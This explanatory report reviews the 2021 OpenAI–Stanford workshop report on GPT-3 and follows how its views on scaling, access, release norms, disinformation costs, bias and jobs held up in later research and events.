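# The 2021 OpenAI–Stanford workshop report on GPT-3's capabilities and societal impact

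## What was the 2020 workshop, and what kind of report did it produce?

On 14 October 2020, researchers from the AI company OpenAI, Stanford University and several other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed dense language model (one that uses its whole network to process every piece of text). Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the discussion in an eight-page report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. The report contains no experiments or new data. It records the views of computer scientists, linguists, philosophers, political scientists and others on what large language models can and cannot do, and what would happen if many people used them.

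### GPT-3 in 2020

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. In a short Stanford article about the same workshop, *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, Lynch (2021) compared this to autocomplete on a phone. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Tamkin and colleagues put its training text at 570 gigabytes. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text.

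The 570-gigabyte figure slightly understates the size of the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives that figure only for a filtered copy of the web archive Common Crawl, which supplied about 60% of the training mix. The rest came from another collection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

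The larger model also changed how people could use a language model. Until then, getting good results on a particular task usually required fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and adjusting the parameters to fit them. With few-shot learning, the user puts some worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. One prompt that Brown and colleagues used starts with "Alice went to visit her friend ____", followed by an arrow and the answer, "Bob". The next case says that George bought "a ball, a glove, and a ____", followed by an arrow but no answer, so the natural continuation is "bat".

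That prompt comes from a test called LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the text indicates that the answer is a single word, so the model also gives some probability to longer continuations that are valid English. Examples make the format clear. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, against 68.0% for the best earlier system. With exactly one example it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish a pattern. Part of the test had leaked into the training data, though Brown and colleagues estimated that the effect was negligible. GPT-3 did worse than a much smaller fine-tuned model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, scoring 29.9% with examples in the prompt against the smaller model's 36.6%.

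Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the GPT-3 paper to May 2020. Lynch gives July, which is when the model became an internet sensation. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened an API, which let outsiders use its models while the models stayed on the company's computers. The API was in private beta, so people had to apply for access. On 22 September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft and that the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications. When the workshop met three weeks later, GPT-3 was already a commercial product, but most researchers could not yet try it.

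### Who wrote the report, and under what rule

The report came out on 4 February 2021, and Lynch's article the day after. Of the four authors, Alex Tamkin was at Stanford and Miles Brundage at OpenAI. Deep Ganguli was at Stanford and at the AI Index, a Stanford project that publishes a yearly statistical survey of the field. Jack Clark was also listed under the AI Index but, according to a footnote, did the work while at OpenAI. Half the authors therefore worked on the report as employees of the company that made GPT-3, and Clark had also co-authored the GPT-3 paper. Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, describes Ganguli, then research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reading that paper one night in May 2020 and worrying about where it led.

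The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use what they hear, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else present. The rule is meant to let people talk openly, and some of the franker remarks in the report may well depend on it.

It also makes them harder to weigh. A reader might judge an argument for keeping tight control over access to GPT-3 differently if it came from an OpenAI employee rather than a linguist with no stake in the company, and the report gives no way to tell which it was. Tamkin and colleagues report no votes and include no reference list. The text has links, and a footnote refers readers to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the trend towards larger models.

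### How much agreement stands behind each statement

The report doesn't name participants or count how many held each view, so readers have to judge the level of support from its wording. Some statements had broad support. Tamkin and colleagues describe it as "widely agreed upon", for example, that developers at the frontier should use their position to set responsible norms for the field. Other passages record disagreements, usually by contrasting what some participants thought with what others thought. Participants differed, for instance, over whether using a model to write propaganda would be any cheaper or more effective than hiring people, though according to Lynch most agreed that somebody should work out those economics before deciding how large the threat was. Some statements come from a single participant, such as the remark that it was "not a dumb thing to ask" whether GPT-3 was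 AGI (artificial general intelligence).

The wording is vaguer just before the sentence about norms, where the report says "participants suggested" that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. That could mean two people or twenty, and nothing in the text shows that the whole group was asked about this guess.

Even the points of broad agreement reflect only the views of the people who were invited. They are decent evidence of what well-informed researchers believed in October 2020, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct.

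Stanford's shorter article blurs these distinctions. Lynch writes that GPT-3 was "edging closer" to general intelligence, the human ability to learn almost anything, and that workshop participants agreed on this but differed over where the model fell short. The longer report records no such agreement. It comes closest in that one remark about AGI, which is part of an unresolved argument over whether GPT-3 understood anything at all.

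The difference is hard to attribute to a journalist's shorthand, because the article lists Tamkin and Ganguli as contributors. Perhaps most participants did lean that way and the four authors found the point too loose to write down as a finding, or perhaps editing reduced a range of views to one sentence. The published record doesn't settle it. But one sentence in a news item is weak evidence for a claim that large, and where the two accounts differ, the longer one is the safer guide because it describes the disagreements separately.

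### The ten research questions

Tamkin and colleagues end with ten questions for future research, four of them about capability. Why do language models improve so much with scale, and could the answer lead to models that scale more efficiently? Will further scale bring causal reasoning, common sense and robustness to unusual inputs, or will those take different techniques? How can researchers find the limits of what a model can do, and can they get it to ask for clarification or abstain when it is uncertain? How can models be designed to learn efficiently from images and other data besides text?

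Another question is what the trade-offs are between different ways of steering a model's output towards certain values. Three more questions are about institutions. The first is how to allocate access to models like GPT-3, and what tests a model should pass to count as safe for a particular use. The second is how universities can help develop guardrails for industry, including by pressing for enough funding to match industry's computing power. The third is how different disciplines can work together on bias in large datasets.

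The remaining two questions are about misuse. One is whether to worry more about profit-seekers producing low-grade spam or about states producing persuasive disinformation. The other is how much money and skill misuse would take compared with the methods malicious actors already have. This is the most tractable of the ten questions, since somebody could actually make that comparison. None of the ten is about employment, although the workshop discussed automation's effect on the labour market.

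### Reception

The trade press noticed the report within three weeks. BigDATAwire's *AI Experts Discuss Implications of GPT-3* (2021) gave a mostly careful summary and pointed out that the participants were unknown. But it said OpenAI led the meeting, whereas Lynch says Stanford's institute convened it, and it said participants "agreed" on what was only a suggestion about a short lead. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, drew on a VentureBeat story. It quoted the passage about the six- to nine-month lead accurately, but wrongly said the paper recommended "stringent action" against bias. Both outlets made the report sound firmer than it is, as Stanford's own article did.

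The workshop report received more lasting notice in March 2021, in the yearly survey from the AI Index (2021). The survey's passage on GPT-3 cites two works on harmful outputs and uses, the workshop report and the paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. This recognition was hardly independent, since the survey lists Clark as co-director of the AI Index and Ganguli as a member of its steering committee. The passage also shares several sentences almost word for word with Lynch's article, including the July date.

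### A different question about the same models

The other paper in that pairing asks how big a language model can be before it is too big, a question the workshop did not take up. Bender and three colleagues want developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that they submitted the paper in October 2020, the month of the workshop, and that Google fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off it.

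They base their estimates of environmental impact on earlier work by Strubell and colleagues. Training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for some 5 tonnes a year. That case is extreme because of the design search. A single training run of BERT, a much smaller language model from Google, used roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Their argument depends less on total emissions than on who is harmed. They write that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan suffer the effects of a warming climate, while the models serve speakers of English and not of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

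"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is just as concerned with data. It argues that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity, and uses GPT-3 as one example. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl by selecting pages that resembled its existing reference texts, which included pages linked by Reddit users. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document, which would rule out training sets as large as GPT-3's. It also argues that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning, so high scores on tests of understanding may be leading research astray. Workshop participants disagreed on this point.

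Tamkin and colleagues assume that developers will keep building larger models. They ask how to study such models, who should have access to them and how to limit the harm. They also raise the possibility of public or private funding to help academics match industry's computing resources, which would allow more large models to be built. They ask what tests could show a model to be unsafe for a given use, but not whether anyone should decline to train one.

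That starting point probably explains some of the report's omissions. The report does not discuss environmental impact, although the GPT-3 paper, which Clark co-wrote, has a section on energy use. The report also omits privacy, while Bender and colleagues at least note that users can extract information that a model has memorised from its training data. It does not address copyright, or whether the people who wrote the books and web pages in the training data had any claim on what OpenAI made from them. It is unclear from the report whether nobody at the workshop raised these subjects or the four authors left them out of their summary.

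## What did participants think GPT-3 could do, and who did they think should have access?

The expectation that models would keep growing came from GPT-3. OpenAI had kept roughly the same design as GPT-2 but enlarged the model and its training text, and Tamkin and colleagues write that participants found it remarkable how much new ability came from that alone. One participant said the growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue in models much larger than GPT-3.

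For this remark, the workshop report links to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When data and computing power do not limit performance, the loss is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts its loss by about 16%, whatever its starting size. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so by this rule its loss should be about 30% lower. The rule does not predict which skills will appear at a given loss, a gap that Ganguli and Clark later examined in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models".

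The comparison to physics slightly overstates how fixed the formula is, because the best way to use computing power turned out to depend on the training recipe. By 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Rethink Priorities estimates that following the newer recipe would produce a model equivalent to GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost. So at least one of the report's ten questions, whether models could scale more efficiently, soon had a partial answer.

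Participants largely agreed that models trained on images and other data as well as text would become more common and more capable. OpenAI released DALL-E, which makes images from text, before the report was published. Participants agreed less about why other kinds of data would help. Some thought the main benefit would be faster learning, and some argued that GPT-3's mixture of prose, tables and computer code already counted as several kinds of data. Others pointed out that people differ in which senses they have and still use language, so no single extra source could be essential.

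Participants also discussed a mismatch between the training objective and what people want. The loss is an average over every symbol in the text, so a wrong digit in someone's age counts no more than a misplaced preposition, even though people care far more about the age. Making the model larger lowers the average without changing how much each error counts, and several participants stressed how hard it would be to optimise for factual accuracy instead.

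### Was scale enough?

Another of the ten questions was whether further scale would be enough or other techniques would be needed. Mathematics is a fairly clean test, because since 2024 developers have added a second stage of training that can be studied separately from model size. In this stage, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

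In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its model R1. Reinforcement learning alone raised one version's score on a 2024 American competition exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, without adding parameters. This is strong evidence for the "other techniques" side. But the starting model had 671 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as GPT-3, though it used only a fraction of them for each piece of text. The result is therefore weak evidence that scale was unnecessary.

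In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language. Tools extended what models could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports that they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that a computer can check line by line. A proof checker gives a model an immediate and reliable signal that a step is wrong, which no amount of extra text can provide.

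Models have also improved outside mathematics. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning, based on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, on which the score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The participants who expected large gains from scale were right about the direction, though others correctly suspected that progress would take more than scale.

### Did GPT-3 understand language?

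Participants disagreed about what would count as understanding. Some thought it required intentions, or the ability to respond to requests in the real world. Others thought GPT-3 failed even weaker tests, such as robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that confuse an AI system but not a person. On this view, a model that is usually right may still lack understanding if it gets rare but important cases wrong.

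Another test was causal knowledge. Some participants argued that language models would inevitably rely on "spurious correlations", patterns that accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it. One disagreed, arguing that a large enough body of text contains natural experiments, which are events that reveal causes even though no researcher arranged them. Economists learn from such events, and perhaps a model could too.

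Other participants objected to treating understanding as a yes-or-no question, because children and adults master things gradually. One person quoted a physicist who claimed to have understood thermodynamics only when teaching it for the third time. Linguists and philosophers also disagree about whether meaning lies in how expressions relate to one another or in their connection to something outside language. A system trained only on text has a much better chance of understanding language if the first view is right.

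Two studies from 2025 show how the argument has developed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs (1,023 for ten discs). Beyond a certain number of discs, accuracy fell to zero, and putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Someone who understood the method should be able to keep applying it. Alex Lawsen replied that the longest answers hit output length limits and that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. The models also date from early 2025, so the paper is better evidence about how to test understanding than about what current systems can do.

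On the other side, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activity represented Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was using an intermediate fact, and had not simply memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin". This answers the complaint about shortcuts in this one case, but doesn't address the demand for intentions.

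Some participants thought that whether GPT-3 understood language mattered less than it seemed. Their example was a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French. The example is good but slightly convenient, since Scrabble players need to know which strings of letters are valid words but not what they mean. Still, a model can be useful or dangerous at many tasks before anyone settles whether it understands them.

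### From capability to access

GPT-3 could summarise, chat, search, and write essays and code, and users kept finding more uses for it. One participant called this range a "capability surface". The model accepts any text as input, so nobody can list all its possible behaviours in advance or test them all before release. Safety therefore depends partly on being able to respond to problems once people are using the model.

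The case for an API was that it lets the developer see what users ask for, filter outputs, limit how much anyone generates and cut off an account. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can do none of this and cannot recall the copies. Even a plan to start with hosted access can fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose parameters leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering it as a hosted service.

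An API can also make misuse easier for people with little skill. Brundage and Clark, who were working on the release of GPT-2, warned with colleagues in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) that a public interface for generating text at scale could be a "substantial threat" for this reason. Figures from Rethink Priorities suggest that in 2022, generating 150 million words through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000 and required almost no expertise. Doing the same with BLOOM, a downloadable model, cost about $240 in computing but might take a very good computer science graduate three months of work. An API is safer than a downloadable model only if the company supervises its use.

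OpenAI later argued that running the API had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, including that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. One workshop participant had suggested that giving access to groups from different parts of society might also reveal social changes before they became widespread.

The participants left open who should get access and why, and how a large community could red-team the model (probe it for possible misuse and work out defences). Outside testers who depend on the company for access have a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering outputs. This would address the incentive problem better than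 appealing to developers' good intentions, but someone would still have to appoint the board and persuade companies to accept it.

### Computing power and disclosure

Another suggestion was to give academics more computing power, so that they could do research to inform how companies deploy models. Academics had far less of it than companies like OpenAI. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, with a range from $15 million to $130 million. He was 85% confident that no academic group had publicly built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3's publication.

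The US government has since taken up the idea on a modest scale. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and other help contributed by federal agencies and companies, including OpenAI. That can support a good deal of testing and smaller-scale training, but it doesn't enable universities to match the companies' largest models. Some of the help also comes from the firms whose products academics might want to criticise.

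A participant also proposed laws requiring disclosure when AI generates text. California already had a narrow law of this kind, which since July 2019 has made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers to build disclosures into AI-generated images, video and audio, but does not cover text.

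The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, does cover text. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic text in a way that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception could cover much of what news organisations publish. The act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule.

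### How long was the lead?

The suggested lead of six to nine months was the workshop's most checkable statement. Whether it was right depends on what it means to "reproduce" a model. Rethink Priorities gives dates that fit several readings:

| What has to happen | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer has a better model (DeepMind's Gopher) | December 2020 | 7 |
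| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 18 to 19 |
| A deliberate copy performs about as well, and researchers can apply for its weights (Meta's OPT-175B) | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can immediately download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | More than 29 |

Gopher falls in the middle of the forecast's range, but it was a better model of a similar kind rather than a copy, and the public did not know it existed for a year. Under Cottier's stricter definition, a replication has the same architecture as the original, is trained from scratch and comes within 2% of its performance. OPT-175B only just qualifies, since it was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests, and Cottier admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

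The intervals also depend on the starting point. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier than it did. Gopher came 11 months after that earlier date, and OPT-175B came 27 months after it. Gopher came only two months after the October 2020 workshop, and OPT-175B nearly 19.

DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model. According to Rethink Priorities, it didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be until OpenAI published its results. A less wealthy group could read the same paper and still be unable to afford the training. So the forecast was about right for how long OpenAI would stay ahead of its best-funded rivals, but far too short for how long it would take before outsiders could run an equal model without supervision. The shorter period matters more for setting norms among developers, and the longer one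 matters more for judging what an API protects against.

That longer period has since shrunk. For the most recent estimate, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a common index of test scores to find when a publicly available proprietary model first matched today's best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare test scores, not copies of a particular model, and companies may have had stronger models they had not released.

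In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a similar average lag of four months since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months. The lag is longer for some skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Models half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in that comparison, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

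### Release norms from GPT-2 to Mythos

Before the workshop, OpenAI had tried to set a norm for releases with GPT-2. In February 2019 it released a version with 124 million parameters and held back the larger ones, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model nine months after the first. Meanwhile, four universities and research centres studied the model under agreements with the company. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums but no clear sign of anyone carrying it out, though they acknowledged that state-backed groups would be harder to observe. Withholding the model did not fully control access to it, since students at two universities replicated GPT-2 independently and one of the two efforts led to a public release.

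By June 2022 several companies were selling access to large models. In the joint statement *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), OpenAI and two of its competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended publishing rules against misuse and enforcing them with filters, monitoring and limits on use. They also recommended testing models, documenting their weaknesses, and ensuring decent treatment for the workers who review outputs. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft expressed support. The statement was close to what the workshop had hoped for, but it was voluntary, drew mainly on experience with APIs, and set no level of danger at which a company should refuse to release a model.

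OpenAI and Brundage later disagreed about why the company had been cautious with GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" to an old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress, and therefore favoured "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from their use. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, who had left the company, objected publicly. He praised most of the post but said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He argued that GPT-2's release in stages was itself an example of iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence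 of imminent danger, and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The 2019 paper supports Brundage's account of the history. The reasons it gives for the delay, to study specific kinds of misuse and to give people time to adapt, are much the same as those OpenAI now gives for iterative deployment. Brundage co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent evidence, but it predates the dispute by more than five years. OpenAI also seems to have changed its wording. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes a version of the post that called the caution "disproportionate" and said the company "didn't release" GPT-2. The post now says "initially didn't release".

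OpenAI moved partway back towards openness. Willison (2025) quotes its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announcing the company's first open language model since GPT-2. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b that August but kept its most capable models behind its API.

In 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding models, this time by restricting who could use them. From April it gave about 150 organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released two forms of one model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Everyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and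 infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. With the November versions, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's own verification programmes.

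## What did the report say about disinformation, bias and jobs, and what has happened since?

Tamkin and colleagues report that the workshop participants disagreed about how much propaganda to expect, which matters because restricting access to a model makes sense only if people would otherwise misuse it. One participant was sceptical because photography and Photoshop had caused similar fears and had already made the public more wary. Participants also disagreed about whether machines would be cheaper than human writers. One imagined future models that could be highly persuasive on any subject. Another thought platforms might become unable to recognise disinformation from its text and would have to rely on metadata, such as which account posted it and when.

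In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues had already tested whether people could recognise machine-written news. They took 25 headlines from a news site and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. Some 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article they read. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention. People were also right 52% of the time with articles of about 500 words. For the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were correct.

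Text that passes for a journalist's work doesn't necessarily change readers' minds, and the same paper reported little immediate threat. OpenAI had monitored online forums and found no successful misuse, and threat analysts told the company they had seen no change in state-backed operations. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that if a propaganda bot wrote nonsense even 1% of the time, somebody would still have to check its posts.

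### What would machine-written propaganda cost?

Since the workshop, Rethink Priorities has estimated that generating 150 million words by machine costs $4,000, or less than three cents per thousand words.

Musser (2023), then at Georgetown University, collected press reports on the pay and output of writers at Russian propaganda outfits. The paper, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, quotes the workshop's call for such a study. The writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, or an average of about $0.44 per post. A post of 40 tokens, the word fragments that models process, is roughly 30 words long, so 150 million words make about 5 million posts. Paying people to write them would cost about $2.2 million, roughly 550 times the cost of the API.

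But that assumes nobody reads the posts before they go out. In Musser's model, a person reviews each one and throws away the bad ones. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, p the share of the model's posts that are usable, and IC the computing cost per post. The model saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

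Since computing costs so little, this condition is roughly α > 1/p. Suppose reviewing is five times as fast as writing. Ignoring computing, the 5 million posts then cost $440,000 if all the model's output is usable, $880,000 if half is, and the full $2.2 million if only a fifth is.

Nobody knew the real reviewing speed, so Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 sets of plausible values, with α ranging from 2 to 10. On average, a language model started to save money once about 25% of its output was usable. A highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. The participants who expected automation to be cheaper were therefore probably right, but the saving is closer to a factor of three than to 550, because people still have to check the output. For a campaign of 10 million tweets, the saving is over $3 million, which seems unlikely to determine whether a government runs one.

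The cost model covers only writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. It may also understate the appeal of automation, because a language model can word every post differently. Human propagandists tend to paste the same text repeatedly, which helps platforms catch them.

Musser also estimated how much an API provider could raise the cost of propaganda by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. If each post had a 10% chance of detection, propagandists would do better to return to human writers, and monitoring could add as much as $3.5 million to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign. But if propagandists could download an unmonitored model that was 90% as good, they would switch to it, and even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000. Open-weight models are now only months behind those offered through APIs, so API monitoring offers much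 weaker protection against propaganda than it did in 2020.

### Misuse and persuasion in practice

GPT-3 was misused in more ways than the workshop had discussed. In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by Brundage and seven colleagues, described two years of running the API. The company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

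OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI's experience is some evidence on the report's question of whether to worry more about spammers or states, but a company can count only the misuse it detects, and a competent intelligence service would be harder to detect than a spammer.

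The prediction about persuasion has held up better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults across 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions about 9 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with control groups. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the shift was about 16 points. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

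Those participants had agreed to take part in a political conversation, whereas a propagandist first has to find an audience. The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 had mixed success at this. The Record (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the company banned accounts behind both. The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, apparently without its local staff knowing who was behind it, and used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. Some of their stories spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice.

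Published articles and official denials show that the stories spread, but not whether any reader came to believe them. The experiment by Hackenburg's team measured changes of opinion, but didn't test whether people would have chosen to talk to the model. The two results shouldn't be multiplied to estimate how many people were persuaded, because skimming a planted article is different from having the kind of conversation the team tested.

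### Bias

The report says that GPT-3 had racial, gender and religious biases. Brown and colleagues had measured some of these in the GPT-3 paper. They gave the model phrases such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested. When they changed the phrase to "The competent detective was a", the average bias toward male words became much stronger. If their scores use natural logarithms, a female word went from about a third as likely as a male one to about an eighth. With "incompetent", the average was almost the same as with the neutral phrase.

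They also had the model complete sentences about followers of six religions, and found that "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with the other religions. In January 2021 Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou studied this further in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. Far fewer did when the prompt named another religious group. Adding a favourable description of Muslims to the prompt cut the share of violent completions to 20% at best, still higher than for the other groups.

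Finding such a pattern is easier than deciding what the model should do instead. Several participants argued that there is no universal definition of success because appropriate language depends so much on context. A novelist may need bigoted language for a character, but a program that screens job applicants should not. People usually analyse bias for a particular use, which made it hard to see how changing GPT-3's training data could fix bias in a model with thousands of uses. One participant said that every dataset is biased in some way, so the task is to address harmful biases according to some moral or legal standard.

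Some participants went further and suggested that companies like OpenAI lacked the standing to choose that standard for society. This is a strong objection, but a developer that declines to choose still releases a model with whatever tendencies its training text produced. Another participant compared the problem to content moderation, which suggests a partial solution. Online platforms disagree about a great deal but all act against child sexual abuse material and serious threats, and discrimination law already lists protected groups. A developer could start from those areas of agreement and leave the harder questions to more public processes.

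Participants discussed nine possible remedies, which act at different stages:

| Where the remedy acts | What participants discussed |
|---|---|
| Training data | Changing the data to reduce bias; tagging it so that the model learns to tell kinds of content apart |
| Further training | Fine-tuning on text with desired properties; reinforcement learning from human feedback; making models more "fact-aware" |
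| Prompts and outputs | Writing prompts that draw on the model's own knowledge; filtering its output with a second model |
| Testing | Larger sets of bias tests before release; red-teaming with trusted partners and through limited commercial use |

Nobody considered any of these measures a complete solution. Human feedback raises the question of who the raters are and who chooses them. A filter that blocks slurs can also silence members of the targeted groups who have reclaimed those words. Some participants therefore wanted developers to avoid certain uses. They saw little risk in using a model to recognise patterns in text, but danger in using one to run a suicide hotline.

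Several of the remedies became standard within a few years. By March 2022 OpenAI was using classifiers to remove toxic material from its training data and to detect outputs that broke its rules. It admitted that it had not filtered GPT-3's training data aggressively enough. Its InstructGPT models, trained with human feedback to follow instructions, were far more popular with developers than the original GPT-3. ChatGPT used the same approach that November, and other large developers adopted it. Commercial appeal probably helped spread this remedy as much as concern about bias did. Tagging never became as common.

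OpenAI also found that academic bias tests often missed what mattered in real use. It said, for example, that tests measuring only gender bias in occupations were too narrow. That criticism applies to its own GPT-3 probe too, and it supports the workshop participants who thought bias had to be judged in context.

Later training has made open prejudice much rarer but has not removed the underlying associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in February 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a method from psychology. They had models pair words or names with other words and then choose between two people, rather than asking directly about a group. All eight models had been trained to behave acceptably, yet stereotypes were widespread across race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest people with African, Asian,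 Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs. Newer models may do better, but an inoffensive answer to a direct question is still weak evidence that a model will treat job applicants fairly.

### Jobs

The report's discussion of employment was about which reading and writing jobs language models should take over, and it made no forecast. Participants observed that some of these jobs, such as creative writing, are enjoyable, while others, such as content moderation, can be traumatising. One participant thought that leaving the decision to companies would probably have bad consequences. The report also mentioned that essay writing and marking would change in schools, but gave no detail.

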